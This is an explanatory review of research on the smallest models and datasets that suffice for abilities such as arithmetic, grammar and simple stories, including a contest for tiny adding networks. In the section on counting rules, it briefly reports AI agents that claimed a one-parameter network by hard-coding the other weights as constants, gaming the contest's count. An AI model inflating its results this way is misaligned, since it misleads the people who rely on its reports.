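Variation between random seeds can also produce a jump, because some runs may learn a task while others of the same model size do not, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Even if the share of successful runs rises gradually with size, a researcher who trains one model per size may see a sudden change, at a size that depends on luck. Unlike in Schaeffer's explanation, the individual models really do differ sharply.

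### How the model is used

Researchers often measure an ability in a pretrained model that answers in one attempt, but people rarely use models that way. According to Du and colleagues, researchers considered problems like those in GSM8K impossible for pretrained language models before chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its working before it answers. Du and colleagues also note that instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K. Either method can make a model succeed at a size that would otherwise be too small, without adding parameters.

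The computation a model does at the time of use can greatly affect its accuracy. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on three kinds of logical problem, one of which asks whether a path connects two points in a network. The networks had 5 to 101 points, with 500 problems for each size. With reasoning (text the model generates for itself before answering) switched off, accuracy soon fell to that of a coin toss as the problems grew. With reasoning switched on at any level, the model was almost always right, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. A titration on these problems would therefore find GPT-5.2 too small if reasoning were off and large enough if it were on.

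Tools reduce what the model has to do itself. If four of the ten steps in the invented example are arithmetic and a calculator always gets them right, the model has to get only the other six right. The size needed for 50% correct answers then falls from 3.8 billion to about 750 million parameters. Repeated attempts can also let a smaller model suffice. The model with 100 million parameters solves 10.7% of problems at the first attempt, but with 16 independent attempts it would solve 84% at least once. This helps only if something can pick out the correct attempt, as automatic tests can for computer programs.

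Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed, also changes the minimum. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with small models trained on chess games and then on chess puzzles. Reinforcement learning substantially raised the share of puzzles that models solved at the first attempt. On hard puzzles it sometimes led models to correct moves they had hardly ever made before, though it also reinforced wrong moves. Among models given the same amount of reinforcement learning, the loss after pretraining still predicted the final score well, so the link between loss and ability can hold after later training.

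### Predicting scores from smaller models

Most methods for predicting benchmark scores first predict a loss from the model's size and data, then convert that loss into a score. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia and colleagues do this by training a series of small models and using their losses on the correct answers. According to Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, that method covers only tests in which the model ranks given options, and it isn't clear how to extend it to written answers or working programs. In their review of the field, Lourie and colleagues note that Snell and colleagues (2024) are among several groups that relate performance to pretraining loss.

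Krajewski and colleagues at Apple compared the two-stage approach with a formula that predicts the score directly from training compute. On models trained with more compute than those used for the fit, the direct formula had an average relative error of about 2%, compared with more than 6% for the two-stage methods. The two-stage methods did worse because converting loss to a score magnifies errors in the predicted loss.

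For many tasks, no simple formula predicts scores from loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Scores on the rest got worse, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped. The trend also depended on the setup. For example, scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the models of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in another group's models. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training corpora looked better.

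A task on which scores jump suddenly still has a boundary between sufficient and insufficient combinations of model size and data. A researcher could locate it by training models on both sides, although results from small models wouldn't predict it. Tasks on which scores rise and fall are harder, because a model might pass while a larger one trained on the same text fails, so no single curve separates the combinations that suffice from those that don't.

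The good results at Apple and the bad ones in the re-examination are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks and found that prediction becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) has a similar result for GSM8K, where the fitted formula was unstable until the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target. For irregular tasks, one option is to replace the fixed formula with a neural network. The network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) learns from the records of earlier models how scores tend to develop. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. But it predicts a model's later scores from those the model has already achieved during training, so it can't be solved for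 the smallest sufficient model as a formula can.

Even a good prediction of loss leaves the minimum uncertain. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* describes an analysis of 485 models by researchers at MIT and IBM, who concluded that the best achievable error in predicting loss is about 4%, because results vary between seeds. In the worked example for a loss of 2.5, an error of 4% either way puts the size floor anywhere between 105 and 245 million parameters. The researchers also found that formulas fitted to large models can predict the losses of smaller ones, as a search for the smallest model requires.

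### The nearest two-way sweeps

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv, for papers since June 2025 on reasoning, school mathematics and code, found no study that varies model size and training data independently to locate the boundary for such an ability. The searches didn't cover agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools, or anything published outside arXiv, so such a study may exist.

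The closest match is the work by Krajewski and colleagues. They trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters and the longest runs with 350 billion tokens. Their main set covered 48 compute budgets and five ratios of tokens to parameters, up to 160. About three quarters of the text came from the web and the rest was code and mathematics. The benchmarks included GSM8K and HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs. They then described the score Q, the fraction of correct answers, with a formula much like the one for loss:

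−log Q = A/N^a + B/D^b

The constants differ for each benchmark, and the formula has no equivalent of E because it assumes that a large enough model with enough data would answer everything correctly. On runs left out of the fit, its average error was 1.8 percentage points. Solving it for a target score gives a size floor for the ability itself:

N_min = (A/(−log Q))^(1/a)

Krajewski and colleagues don't take this step, but it shows how strongly the minimum size depends on the target. Raising the target from 50% to 90% makes −log Q about 6.6 times smaller, so if a were 0.4, the minimum size would be about 110 times as large. It would again be a constant fraction of the compute-optimal size, because E cancelled out of the ratio derived for loss.

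The study has gaps as a search for the smallest sufficient model and dataset. Krajewski and colleagues set no target score, and they tuned the learning rate on a small model and transferred it to the others. When they tested how well their compute formula extrapolates, they left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because such scores are noisy, but finding the minimum requires some of those failures. Models trained on 160 tokens per parameter are also far less overtrained than models near the minimum size would be. In a further series trained only on C4, a collection of web text, models stayed at chance on code and mathematics at every budget tried, so the formula's constants hold only for one mixture of text. However, the researchers published the losses and scores of all their models, so anyone could draw a rough boundary for a chosen GSM8K score.

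Shen and colleagues trained a denser grid of models, but on chess. It covered ten model sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and 11 compute budgets, with about 200 million to 52 billion tokens of recorded games. For a given budget, the split between model size and data that minimized loss was also close to the best split for solving puzzles. They then applied reinforcement learning to 36 combinations of pretraining and further training, using four of the sizes. They varied both model size and data on a task that requires planning, but they set no target score and left the hardest group of puzzles out of their overall scores because the models rarely solved any.

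They chose chess because comparable sweeps of leading language models would cost too much. To see whether the pattern extends to mathematics, they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Longer pretraining again led to better scores after reinforcement learning, but they did not vary model size in this experiment.

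## Exact minima on small artificial tasks

Searching for a minimum involves training runs that fail. These runs are practical on small artificial tasks because a program generates the examples and checks every answer, and a network that adds numbers can take as little as five minutes to train on one graphics processor. Researchers have therefore pushed the search for the smallest model much further on these tasks than on language, but nobody has proved that any of the sizes they found is a minimum.

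### The smallest network that adds

AdderBoard (2026), maintained by the machine-learning researcher Papailiopoulos, is a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It must write its answer one digit at a time and feed each digit back in as input for the next, as a language model does with words. The surrounding program may not do any of the adding.

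The contest began when Papailiopoulos gave two AI coding agents the same prompt. Claude Code built a network with 6,080 parameters and Codex built one with 1,644. Other people, many of them also working with AI agents, then cut the size quickly. By spring 2026 the smallest trained network on the list had 62 parameters, and Zarechnev and Claude (2026), in *MicroAdder*, reported one with 57. (Claude is Anthropic's AI model.)

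| Parameters | Accuracy | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | 100% | two layers, 16 numbers to represent each token |
| 1,644 | 99.04% | each pair of digits is a single token |
| 777 | 99.69% | one layer, 7 numbers per token |
| 311 | 99.999% | 4 numbers per token, with products of thin tables in place of large ones |
| 62 | 100% | 3 numbers per token, and a formula with 3 parameters that generates the codes for all ten digits |
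| 57 | 100% | one table of 10 parameters does three jobs |

At one stage, several contestants found that accuracy dropped sharply below about 800 parameters. If they had stopped there, 800 would have looked like the minimum. The 57-parameter network is a fourteenth of that size, so the drop came from the designs in use at the time, not the task.

In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev and Claude started from another contestant's 242-parameter network and shrank it in twelve steps, checking after each that it still got every test sum right. They often decided what to remove by looking at the trained weights. In the 74-parameter network, for example, one row of a table had shrunk almost to zero, so they deleted it. Some changes failed in larger networks but worked in smaller ones. When three parts of the network had to share one set of scaling weights, a 170-parameter version reached only 61.5% accuracy,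 while a 74-parameter version was perfect. A simplification's failure at one size is therefore weak evidence that it will fail at another. Zarechnev, who publishes the code as evindor, describes the write-up as a weekend project and not a real scientific paper, but anyone can rerun the test on the published network.

### How five parameters can add

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports a five-parameter network that gets all 10,010 test sums right, including 10,000 random sums and ten difficult ones. An AI agent designed the network in eight minutes and chose the five values without any training. The design is simple enough to follow step by step. Papailiopoulos divides addition into three parts: lining up the digits, adding each pair, and carrying.

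The network lines up the digits of the two numbers using a position code that repeats every eleven positions. Each number takes up ten positions, starting with the units, and a separator takes up one more, so matching digits are always eleven positions apart and have the same code. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier tokens, can then pick out the right pair.

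To add two digits, the network treats each as an angle, with every unit worth a tenth of a full turn. Attention averages the two angles, and doubling the average gives the angle of their sum. Angles repeat after a full turn, so the sum of 8 and 7, which is 15 tenths of a turn, ends in the same place as 5 tenths. The network outputs the digit whose angle is closest to the result, which is the last digit of the sum.

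To determine whether to carry, the network subtracts the digit it has just written from the sum of that column's two input digits. The difference is 10 if the column produced a carry and 0 if it didn't, or 9 and −1 if the column had also received a carry. A threshold of 4.5 therefore separates carry from no carry. The sum 58 + 67 works out as follows.

| Column | Pair | Previous pair minus previous output | Carry | Total | Output |
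|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 7 | none | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Tens | 5 + 6 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 0 + 0 | 11 − 2 = 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The five parameters are the angle for one unit, the doubling factor, the carry threshold, and two numbers that control how sharply the attention and the carry decision switch.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

A network with hand-set weights shows that a design can represent addition, but not that training could find those weights, so AdderBoard ranks hand-set and trained networks separately. In spring 2026 the smallest hand-set network on the list had 10 parameters. Ganesan's network has 5, and the smallest trained network has more than eleven times as many.

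Zarechnev and Claude estimate that training needs only 1.43 times as many parameters as setting the weights by hand, but that compares their trained network with hand-set networks of 36 to 40 parameters. Compared with the 10-parameter hand-set network, the ratio is 5.7. The trained and hand-set parameter counts are both upper bounds on the minimum, so the true ratio could be larger or smaller than either figure.

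Training needs more parameters than setting weights by hand, partly because it starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. The 57-parameter network uses two units to detect carries. When Zarechnev and Claude trained a version with only one such unit, it got only 60% of digits right, although Ganesan's hand-set design works with a single carry gate of a different kind.

The choice of training examples also matters. In a random sum, a column has a 45% chance of producing a carry by itself and a 10% chance of passing one along, which happens when its two digits add up to 9. A carry that starts in the units and runs through all nine remaining columns, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, turns up about once in two billion random sums. Zarechnev and Claude compensated by starting with 80% carry-heavy examples and phasing them out on a fixed schedule. Networks with 74 parameters then learned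 to add with all three random seeds they tried. An earlier method, which used fewer such examples and withdrew them whenever accuracy rose, had worked for only about one seed in ten at 75 parameters. Zarechnev and Claude list a single successful seed for the 57-parameter network, so the success rate at that size is unknown.

Even in the trained networks, much of the ability comes from the designers. The contest requires a general-purpose training method, but entrants can specialise the architecture as much as they like. The 57-parameter network has a built-in position code that lines up the digits, and a formula that places the ten digits evenly along an arc. Its parameter count therefore measures only what the network still had to learn after its designer had built in knowledge of addition.

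### How the rules shape the record

AdderBoard counts a weight once however many times the network uses it, and it doesn't count fixed position codes. Both rules make a large difference for networks this small. If the table that does three jobs counted once per job, the 57-parameter network would have 77 parameters. The network also contains ten fixed values that don't count, four for the position code and six for the positions of the plus sign and the end marker. A similar contest does count frozen parameters and most other stored numbers, according to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*. Under those rules, the total would be at least 67 if the program stored all ten fixed values in a form that counts.

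The line between a parameter and a constant is a convention, and entrants can exploit it. After the five-parameter result, Ganesan's agents claimed to have reached one parameter by writing the other four weights into the program as constants. A stricter count brought the total back to five. That count still excludes the repeat length of eleven in the position code, a constant that the network needs as much as the five counted parameters.

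The count also doesn't reflect how precise each number is. Some of the hand-set networks on the list depend on 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen significant digits. A network with a few very precise numbers may hold as much information as one with more numbers that are less precise.

The minimum also depends on the target accuracy, and might be larger if the contest required perfect addition. Only about 0.3% of random sums contain a carry that passes through three or more columns, so a network that got all of those wrong and everything else right would still score about 99.7% and qualify.

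The records are therefore upper bounds. Someone might be able to prove that four parameters are too few for one fixed design, but the rules allow any architecture that includes attention and produces its answer one token at a time. Until someone specifies the permitted designs and constants, the exact minimum isn't well defined.

### A sharp boundary in size

With the design held fixed, the minimum model size for a task can be quite sharply defined. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained small transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets. One task was to list the brackets that lead to the most deeply nested point, and the other was to find the largest group of neighbouring brackets with nothing inside them. When they varied both model size and string length, they found a relatively sharp boundary between very small models that could do the task at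 a given length and those that couldn't.

Valle and Reid's experiments come close to a proper search for the smallest sufficient model. They normally tried eight combinations of training settings for each experiment and used ten random seeds, and their sweep of model sizes includes models that fail. The repeated runs were necessary because some models failed completely with one seed and succeeded perfectly with another. But every model was trained on about 1.5 million strings, so the sweep shows how large a model has to be with that much data, not how model size and data trade off.

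The frontier also depends on which strings are in the test, so a model large enough for one version of a task can fail at another that looks almost the same. A model with about a million parameters, trained only on strings with 32 bracket pairs nested 16 deep, solved 99.8% of new strings of the same kind but none of the same length nested to other depths. With a broader mix of depths in training, models did much better on depths they hadn't seen, especially when they learned to write out intermediate steps. When the middle range of depths was missing from training, writing out the steps raised accuracy on those depths from 80.5% to 98.0% without any increase in model size. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the gain was smaller, from 50.9% to 66.7%.

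### The fewest examples

AdderBoard ranks entries by size alone and places no limit on training data. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2024) measured how many examples a transformer with 10.6 million parameters needs to learn to add numbers with up to three digits. When the examples gave the answer backwards, starting with the units, the model went from being unable to add to adding perfectly as the number of examples rose from 1,000 to 4,000. When answers ran in the usual order, it never reached 100% accuracy. The leading digit of a sum can depend on every digit of both numbers, so writing it first is harder.

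Including brief working in the examples further reduced the number needed, to about 2,000, and detailed working reduced it to about 1,000. But working makes each example longer, and the backwards answers without working required the fewest tokens. The most data-efficient format therefore depends on whether examples or tokens are scarce.

Lee and colleagues also looked for the cause of the sudden improvement. The sums of all pairs of numbers up to 100 form a table with 10,000 entries, each equal to a row number plus a column number. A standard algorithm for completing such tables began to succeed when given about 1,500 random entries, and so did the transformer. This suggests that the threshold comes partly from the structure of addition. That can't be the whole explanation, because the algorithm can't complete a row with no known entries. The transformer still added three-digit numbers perfectly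 after the researchers removed 500 of them from its training data, so it had apparently learned something about digits as well as whole numbers. But it had not learned a general method, since none of the models could add numbers with more digits than those in their training data.

Changing the training format can remove the need for a larger model. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on 1,000 examples each. With answers written backwards, the smallest model scored 6%, the middle one 12% and the largest 81%. With detailed working, all three scored above 99%. Someone who tested only backwards answers would have concluded that the two smaller models were insufficient with 1,000 examples.

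### Memorizing and generalizing

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the *critical data size* as the smallest number of training examples with which a given model both fits those examples almost perfectly and reaches a chosen accuracy on unseen ones. In the invented grid of model sizes and data amounts, this is the first passing cell in a model's row.

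They first measured the critical size on modular addition, which Song and Ye also used, with numbers that wrap around at 113. There are 12,769 possible sums. A one-layer transformer trained on 1,000 or 1,500 of them memorized its examples but stayed below 50% accuracy on the rest. With 2,000 examples, it memorized them within about 500 training steps but kept failing on unseen sums long afterward, reaching about 100% accuracy on them after roughly 3,500 steps. This delayed success is called *grokking*. With much more data, the model generalized almost as soon as it had memorized its examples. The critical size for this model and recipe is therefore between 1,500 and 2,000 examples, or roughly 12% to 16% of all possible sums. Stopping the 2,000-example run after 1,000 steps would have led to an overestimate.

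Zhu and colleagues then trained one-layer models to classify film reviews from the IMDB collection as positive or negative. They used 16 widths, from 16 to 256 numbers per token, and trained models of each width on ten amounts of data, from 10% to 100% of the collection. Few other studies vary model size and data separately on a task with a measurable score. The wider the model, the more of the ten data amounts were too small for it to reach 80% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the critical data size grows with model size.

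If that were true in general, the boundary described earlier would have a different shape. The fewest examples needed would start to rise as models grew instead of leveling off, so a large model could fail with an amount of data that is enough for a smaller one. However, Zhu and colleagues had adjusted the training to bring out delayed generalization, multiplying the starting weights by ten and using weak weight decay as the only protection against memorizing. They point out that their result conflicts with the scaling laws for loss, in which larger models need less data. The rising threshold is probably due to their training recipe, since strong weight decay removed a similar problem in *Pre-training under infinite compute*.

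The threshold was also much less distinct on reviews than on arithmetic. Accuracy on IMDB climbed gradually from about 67% to 80% as the amount of data increased. On Yelp, a larger collection of reviews, cutting the data to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. When accuracy changes this gradually, the critical size depends mostly on the target accuracy the researcher chooses.

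### Size, data, time and luck

A puzzle called sparse parity shows why larger models can need fewer examples. The input is a string of random bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones at a few hidden positions is odd or even. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so someone who checked every set could probably find the right one with about 20 examples. Learning the rule through gradual training is much harder, because knowing any two of the three bits doesn't help predict the answer, and a network that is partly right gets almost no signal to guide it.

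In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) showed that when training on this puzzle, a larger network, more examples, more training steps or luckier starting weights can make up for less of another. Wider networks needed fewer examples, because each unit starts with random weights and having more units makes it more likely that some already respond to the right positions.

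On this task, the smallest sufficient network therefore depends on how long it trains and the number of seeds tried, as well as the number of examples. A developer who needs one working model can train a hundred and keep the best, but that doesn't show a forecaster what a typical training run will produce.

### What carries over to large models

Model design should affect the apparent minimum at any scale. AdderBoard contestants could try new designs for addition within minutes, and they cut the record size for trained models by a factor of more than 100. Developers of large language models can make far fewer attempts at each size, so the smallest sizes they report are probably looser upper bounds on the true minimum than AdderBoard's.

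The factor of 100 doesn't carry over to contests on ordinary text, because entrants achieved it by exploiting regularities in the task, such as the fixed spacing between matching digits and the way digits repeat after ten, and ordinary text offers nothing so simple. The sharp thresholds may not carry over either. They occur on tasks where a single rule gives every answer, so a model either has the rule or doesn't. A broad exam tests many abilities, and if models acquire them at different sizes and amounts of data, the overall score will rise gradually, as it did on the reviews.

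Large models must also have a gap between what the network can represent and what training produces, but nobody can measure it in the same way. A person can set the weights for addition by hand because we fully understand how to add. Nobody knows how to write down weights for answering exam questions or fixing software, so every model known to be sufficient for those abilities was trained. Smaller networks with the same abilities may be possible even if no current training method can produce them.

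## How much text and how large a model grammar and simple stories need

Researchers have come closer to finding the smallest model and least training data that suffice for grammar than for any other part of human language. Software can score grammar automatically and even small models do fairly well, so a university can afford enough training runs to see both successes and failures. The usual test uses minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one small respect so that only one is grammatical, such as "The toys in the box are red" and "The toys in the box is red". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP, an English collection, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, each testing one construction.

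### Which abilities level off

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compares RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion words, with twelve models of the same type trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words from Wikipedia and a collection of books. Models of this type learn by filling in hidden words, not by continuing a text. Warstadt's group had trained 25 candidates with different settings on each of the three smaller amounts and ten on 1 billion words, then kept the best three for each amount, so poor settings are a less likely cause of low scores here than in most such studies.

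Zhang and colleagues trained small classifiers to extract linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from each model's internal state. They also tested the models on BLiMP and fine-tuned them on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark that includes yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Ability | Where the improvement came |
|---|---|
| Agreement, as between a noun and its verb | nearly all between 1 million and 10 million words |
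| Syntactic information in the internal state | 90% by about 10 million words |
| Questions and other links between distant words | 90% between 1 million and 100 million words |
| Working out pronouns by common sense | mostly between 1 billion and 30 billion words |
| SuperGLUE tasks | fastest above 1 billion words for most tasks, with little sign of levelling off at 30 billion |
| Fine distinctions between quantifiers, such as "more than two" and "at least two" | never learned well |

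Models probably learn agreement early because it usually links nearby words and many sentences contain several examples. Questions such as "What did Ann say that Tom bought?" are rarer and link words that are further apart.

With 100 million words of training text, the models' accuracy on BLiMP was within 9 points of human accuracy. Training on 300 times as much text raised it by only 6 points. So 100 million words are enough if a gap of 9 points is acceptable, but narrowing the gap to 4 points may take billions.

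*How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021) ran the same twelve models on six other sets of syntax tests. On three of those sets, models trained on less text did as well as or better than those trained on more.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that common sense explains much of the delay on SuperGLUE. People acquire common sense mainly from experience outside language, so a model that learns only from text would need far more text. The models may also represent grammar long before they can use it in a task. But the finding that these tasks require billions of words is less certain than the results for grammar. Zhang and colleagues point out that another group got similar results on such tasks with about 500 million words of distinct text as with 34 billion, when every model trained for the same number of steps. Zhang and colleagues' own models had stopped training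 early, so longer training might have reduced the amount of text they appeared to need.

### A grid of sizes and corpora

*ZhoBLiMP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) varied both the amount of text and the model size for Chinese, whereas the English study varied the text but had no grid of model sizes. It trained models of five sizes on 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 3 billion tokens of text from books. Each of the 20 combinations was run with three random seeds, and each run made one pass through the text. The test covers 118 constructions with 300 minimal pairs each. Native speakers who checked a sample picked the sentence intended as grammatical 94.6% of the time.

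| Parameters | Accuracy after 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| 14 million | 69.9% |
| 70 million | about 75% |
| 160 million | 80.3% |
| 410 million | within 1 point of the largest |
| 1.4 billion | 83.0% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 14 points when the corpus grew from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Increasing it to 1 billion added at least 5 points for most model sizes and 10 for the largest, but increasing it to 3 billion added little more. Much larger models did no better overall. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 82.9%.

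Liu and colleagues conclude that a model needs roughly 500 million parameters and 1 billion tokens to reach about 80%. The gains flatten around that point, but a smaller model can suffice. The model with 160 million parameters scored 78% on 1 billion tokens and passed 80% on 3 billion. For a target of 80%, the grid has the kind of boundary described at the start, with 160 million parameters needing between 1 and 3 billion tokens and 410 million needing only about 1 billion. No model with 70 million parameters passed, though one might with more text.

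Repeating the text greatly reduced the amount needed. The model with 160 million parameters scored 73% after one pass over 100 million tokens, 77.2% after three passes and 77.3% after four. Three passes therefore gave most of the improvement from using ten times as much distinct text, with less than a third of the compute. Studies of English had suggested that about 100 million tokens are enough for grammar, but their models were usually trained for 20 passes or more. Liu and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference between 100 million and 1 billion tokens to the number of passes rather than to the language.

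Scores vary widely between constructions. The best of the new models scored above 70% on 95 of the 118 constructions. None of them did on the other 23, although scores on 13 of those rose consistently with size. Scores on quantifiers improved most with scale. Qwen2.5 went from 31.5% at 500 million parameters to 71.2% at 32 billion. A few hundred million parameters are enough for an average of 80%, but even the largest model in the grid falls short of 70% on some constructions.

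On at least four groups of constructions, accuracy fell during training before it rose, so a model trained on a little text can do worse on them than one trained on almost none. One set of pairs contrasts the Chinese for "That man will do what?" with the unacceptable "Any man will do what?" Early in training, the model began to score the phrase "any man" higher, whatever followed. It learned to take the rest of the sentence into account only after about 100 million tokens.

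The study passes three of the five tests of a titration. It varies size and data independently, includes runs well below the target, and repeats every run with different seeds. However, all the models shared one learning rate and batch size, so some were probably badly tuned for their size. The 80% figure also came from the shape of the curves rather than a target set beforehand.

### Stories for small children

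Recognising grammatical sentences is easier than writing a sensible paragraph. Models with about 125 million parameters trained on general text often lose coherence after a few words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) investigated whether this was because English is complicated or because general text covers too many subjects. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words a three- or four-year-old would understand. To vary the stories, they asked for each one to include three words chosen at random from a list of about 1,500, and often a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending.

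Eldan and Li trained models of about 1 million to 80 million parameters on these stories. They wrote about 50 story openings, many of which ended mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times. GPT-4 graded the completions out of ten, as a teacher would, for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. The four small models in this table all have eight layers.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
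|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| 2.5 million | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| 8.3 million | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| 28 million | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| GPT-2, 774 million, trained on web pages | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

Consistency improved most between 1 million and 2.5 million parameters. Simple reasoning seems to need somewhat larger models. In one story opening, Lily likes cats and dogs and asks her mother for a dog. Her mother refuses, and the opening ends with "so instead she asked". The model with 2.5 million parameters had Lily ask her mother for a dog again, while one with 33 million had her ask her father for a cat.

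A model's shape matters as well as its size. A single-layer model with 21 million parameters got some facts right but failed every prompt that required it to keep track of the story. It also followed instructions less well than an eight-layer model with 8.3 million parameters. Eldan and Li found that factual knowledge depended more on the width of the layers, while keeping track of the story depended more on the number of layers. A search that varied only width would therefore find a different minimum size from one that varied only depth.

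The experiment shows that a few million parameters are enough to write fairly coherent stories with a tiny vocabulary. But the scores rise gradually and the experiment sets no passing score, so the minimum could be 2.5 million parameters or 28 million, depending on what score counts as coherent. High scores are also hard to interpret, since GPT-4 gave its own completions only 8.75 for grammar. The comparison with GPT-2 favours the small models, because they were trained only on the style of story used in the test, while GPT-2 was trained on web pages about many subjects. Eldan and Li varied model size but not the amount of text, so they did not find how few stories would have been enough.

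### Budgets set by what children hear

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, limits how much text competitors can use to train their models. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes two main tracks, one limited to fewer than 10 million words and the other to fewer than 100 million. The limits are meant to be realistic for a developing child. Zhang and colleagues put the input of human learners at about 10 million to 100 million words. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) compare 100 million tokens to the amount of language a 13-year-old has encountered.

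Only the number of words in the competition's text is realistic for a child. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that competitors may go through the text ten times and use as much compute as they like, so a model in the larger track can process a billion words. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first edition was similar to what children are exposed to. The rest came from other high-quality collections.

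Unlike a titration, the BabyLM contest fixes the amount of text, and entrants compete for the highest score. Each entry still shows that this amount of text is enough to reach its score, and competitors have a strong incentive to find better training methods. The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks was a model that learns by filling in hidden words, with the choice of hidden words changing during training. The contest used only English through 2025, but its call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), announces a multilingual edition for 2026. A separate Chinese contest, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), also began that year.

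BLiMP scores give some idea of what a model loses by training on so little text. Liu and colleagues cite a result from the first BabyLM challenge, in which a model with 125 million parameters scored 75% after 20 passes over 100 million tokens. They measured 76% for an English model with 160 million parameters trained on about 200 billion tokens, a difference of only one point. Renduchintala and Bhatia found a larger difference. Their model with 124 million parameters scored 74.8% after 20 passes over 100 million tokens of web text, and 80.1% when it had 10 billion tokens. Meta's Llama-3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 84.2%. The three comparisons use different text and training methods, so the loss from training on a child-sized amount of text could be anything from one point to almost ten.

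### The same amount of different text

Changing the training text can matter more than adding to it. *Data Efficient Pre-training for Language Models* (Paraskeva, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) compared the story collection with the larger BabyLM corpus, which contains speech to children, dialogue, books and Wikipedia articles. The study trained 180 models, with three runs for each combination of corpus, model size (17, 58 or 91 million parameters) and amount of text (nine amounts from 2 million to 160 million tokens, plus the full corpus).

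At 160 million tokens, the models trained on BabyLM text scored 71% to 73% on BLiMP, and those trained on stories scored 61% to 63%. The story-trained models of every size stopped improving on BLiMP at around 64 million tokens, and even the full collection, more than twice as large as the biggest sample, brought no significant improvement. A model with 17 million parameters can therefore reach 70% with BabyLM text, but none of the three sizes reached it with any amount of story text. The stories are probably too simple and too similar in structure to teach many of the constructions that BLiMP tests. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the gap was smaller and additional stories kept helping.

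The best training text also depends on the skill. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained the same kinds of model on either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or the 2026 BabyLM corpus, using 10 million or 37 million words from each and two random seeds. Models trained on BabyLM text scored higher on the BLiMP grammar test in all 20 comparisons. For a distilled model with 58 million parameters, the advantage averaged 7.6 points with 10 million words and 10.6 with 37 million.

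On a test of tracking objects as someone moves them between boxes, training on the encyclopedia gave better scores in 18 of the 20 comparisons. For the same distilled model, its advantage averaged 19.6 points with the smaller budget and 4.9 with the larger. These scores varied considerably between seeds, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The reversal still means that the more data-efficient corpus for grammar can be less efficient for another skill.

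Renduchintala and Bhatia made a much smaller change to the text. For each of the nine BLiMP constructions on which their model scored lowest, all below 50%, they trained a separate model after replacing 1% of the 100 million training tokens with documents written by a larger model. Each document contained a sentence with the construction, about 3,000 such sentences in all. Everything else stayed the same. Accuracy rose on eight of the nine constructions. Adding the same amount of unrelated synthetic text had little effect or lowered accuracy, so the improvement came from the examples themselves.

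Renduchintala and Bhatia also give Llama-3 70B's scores on four of these constructions. That model has more than 500 times as many parameters and was trained on more than 150,000 times as much text.

| Construction | Small model | Small model with targeted text | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where "ever" can follow "only" | 20.9% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
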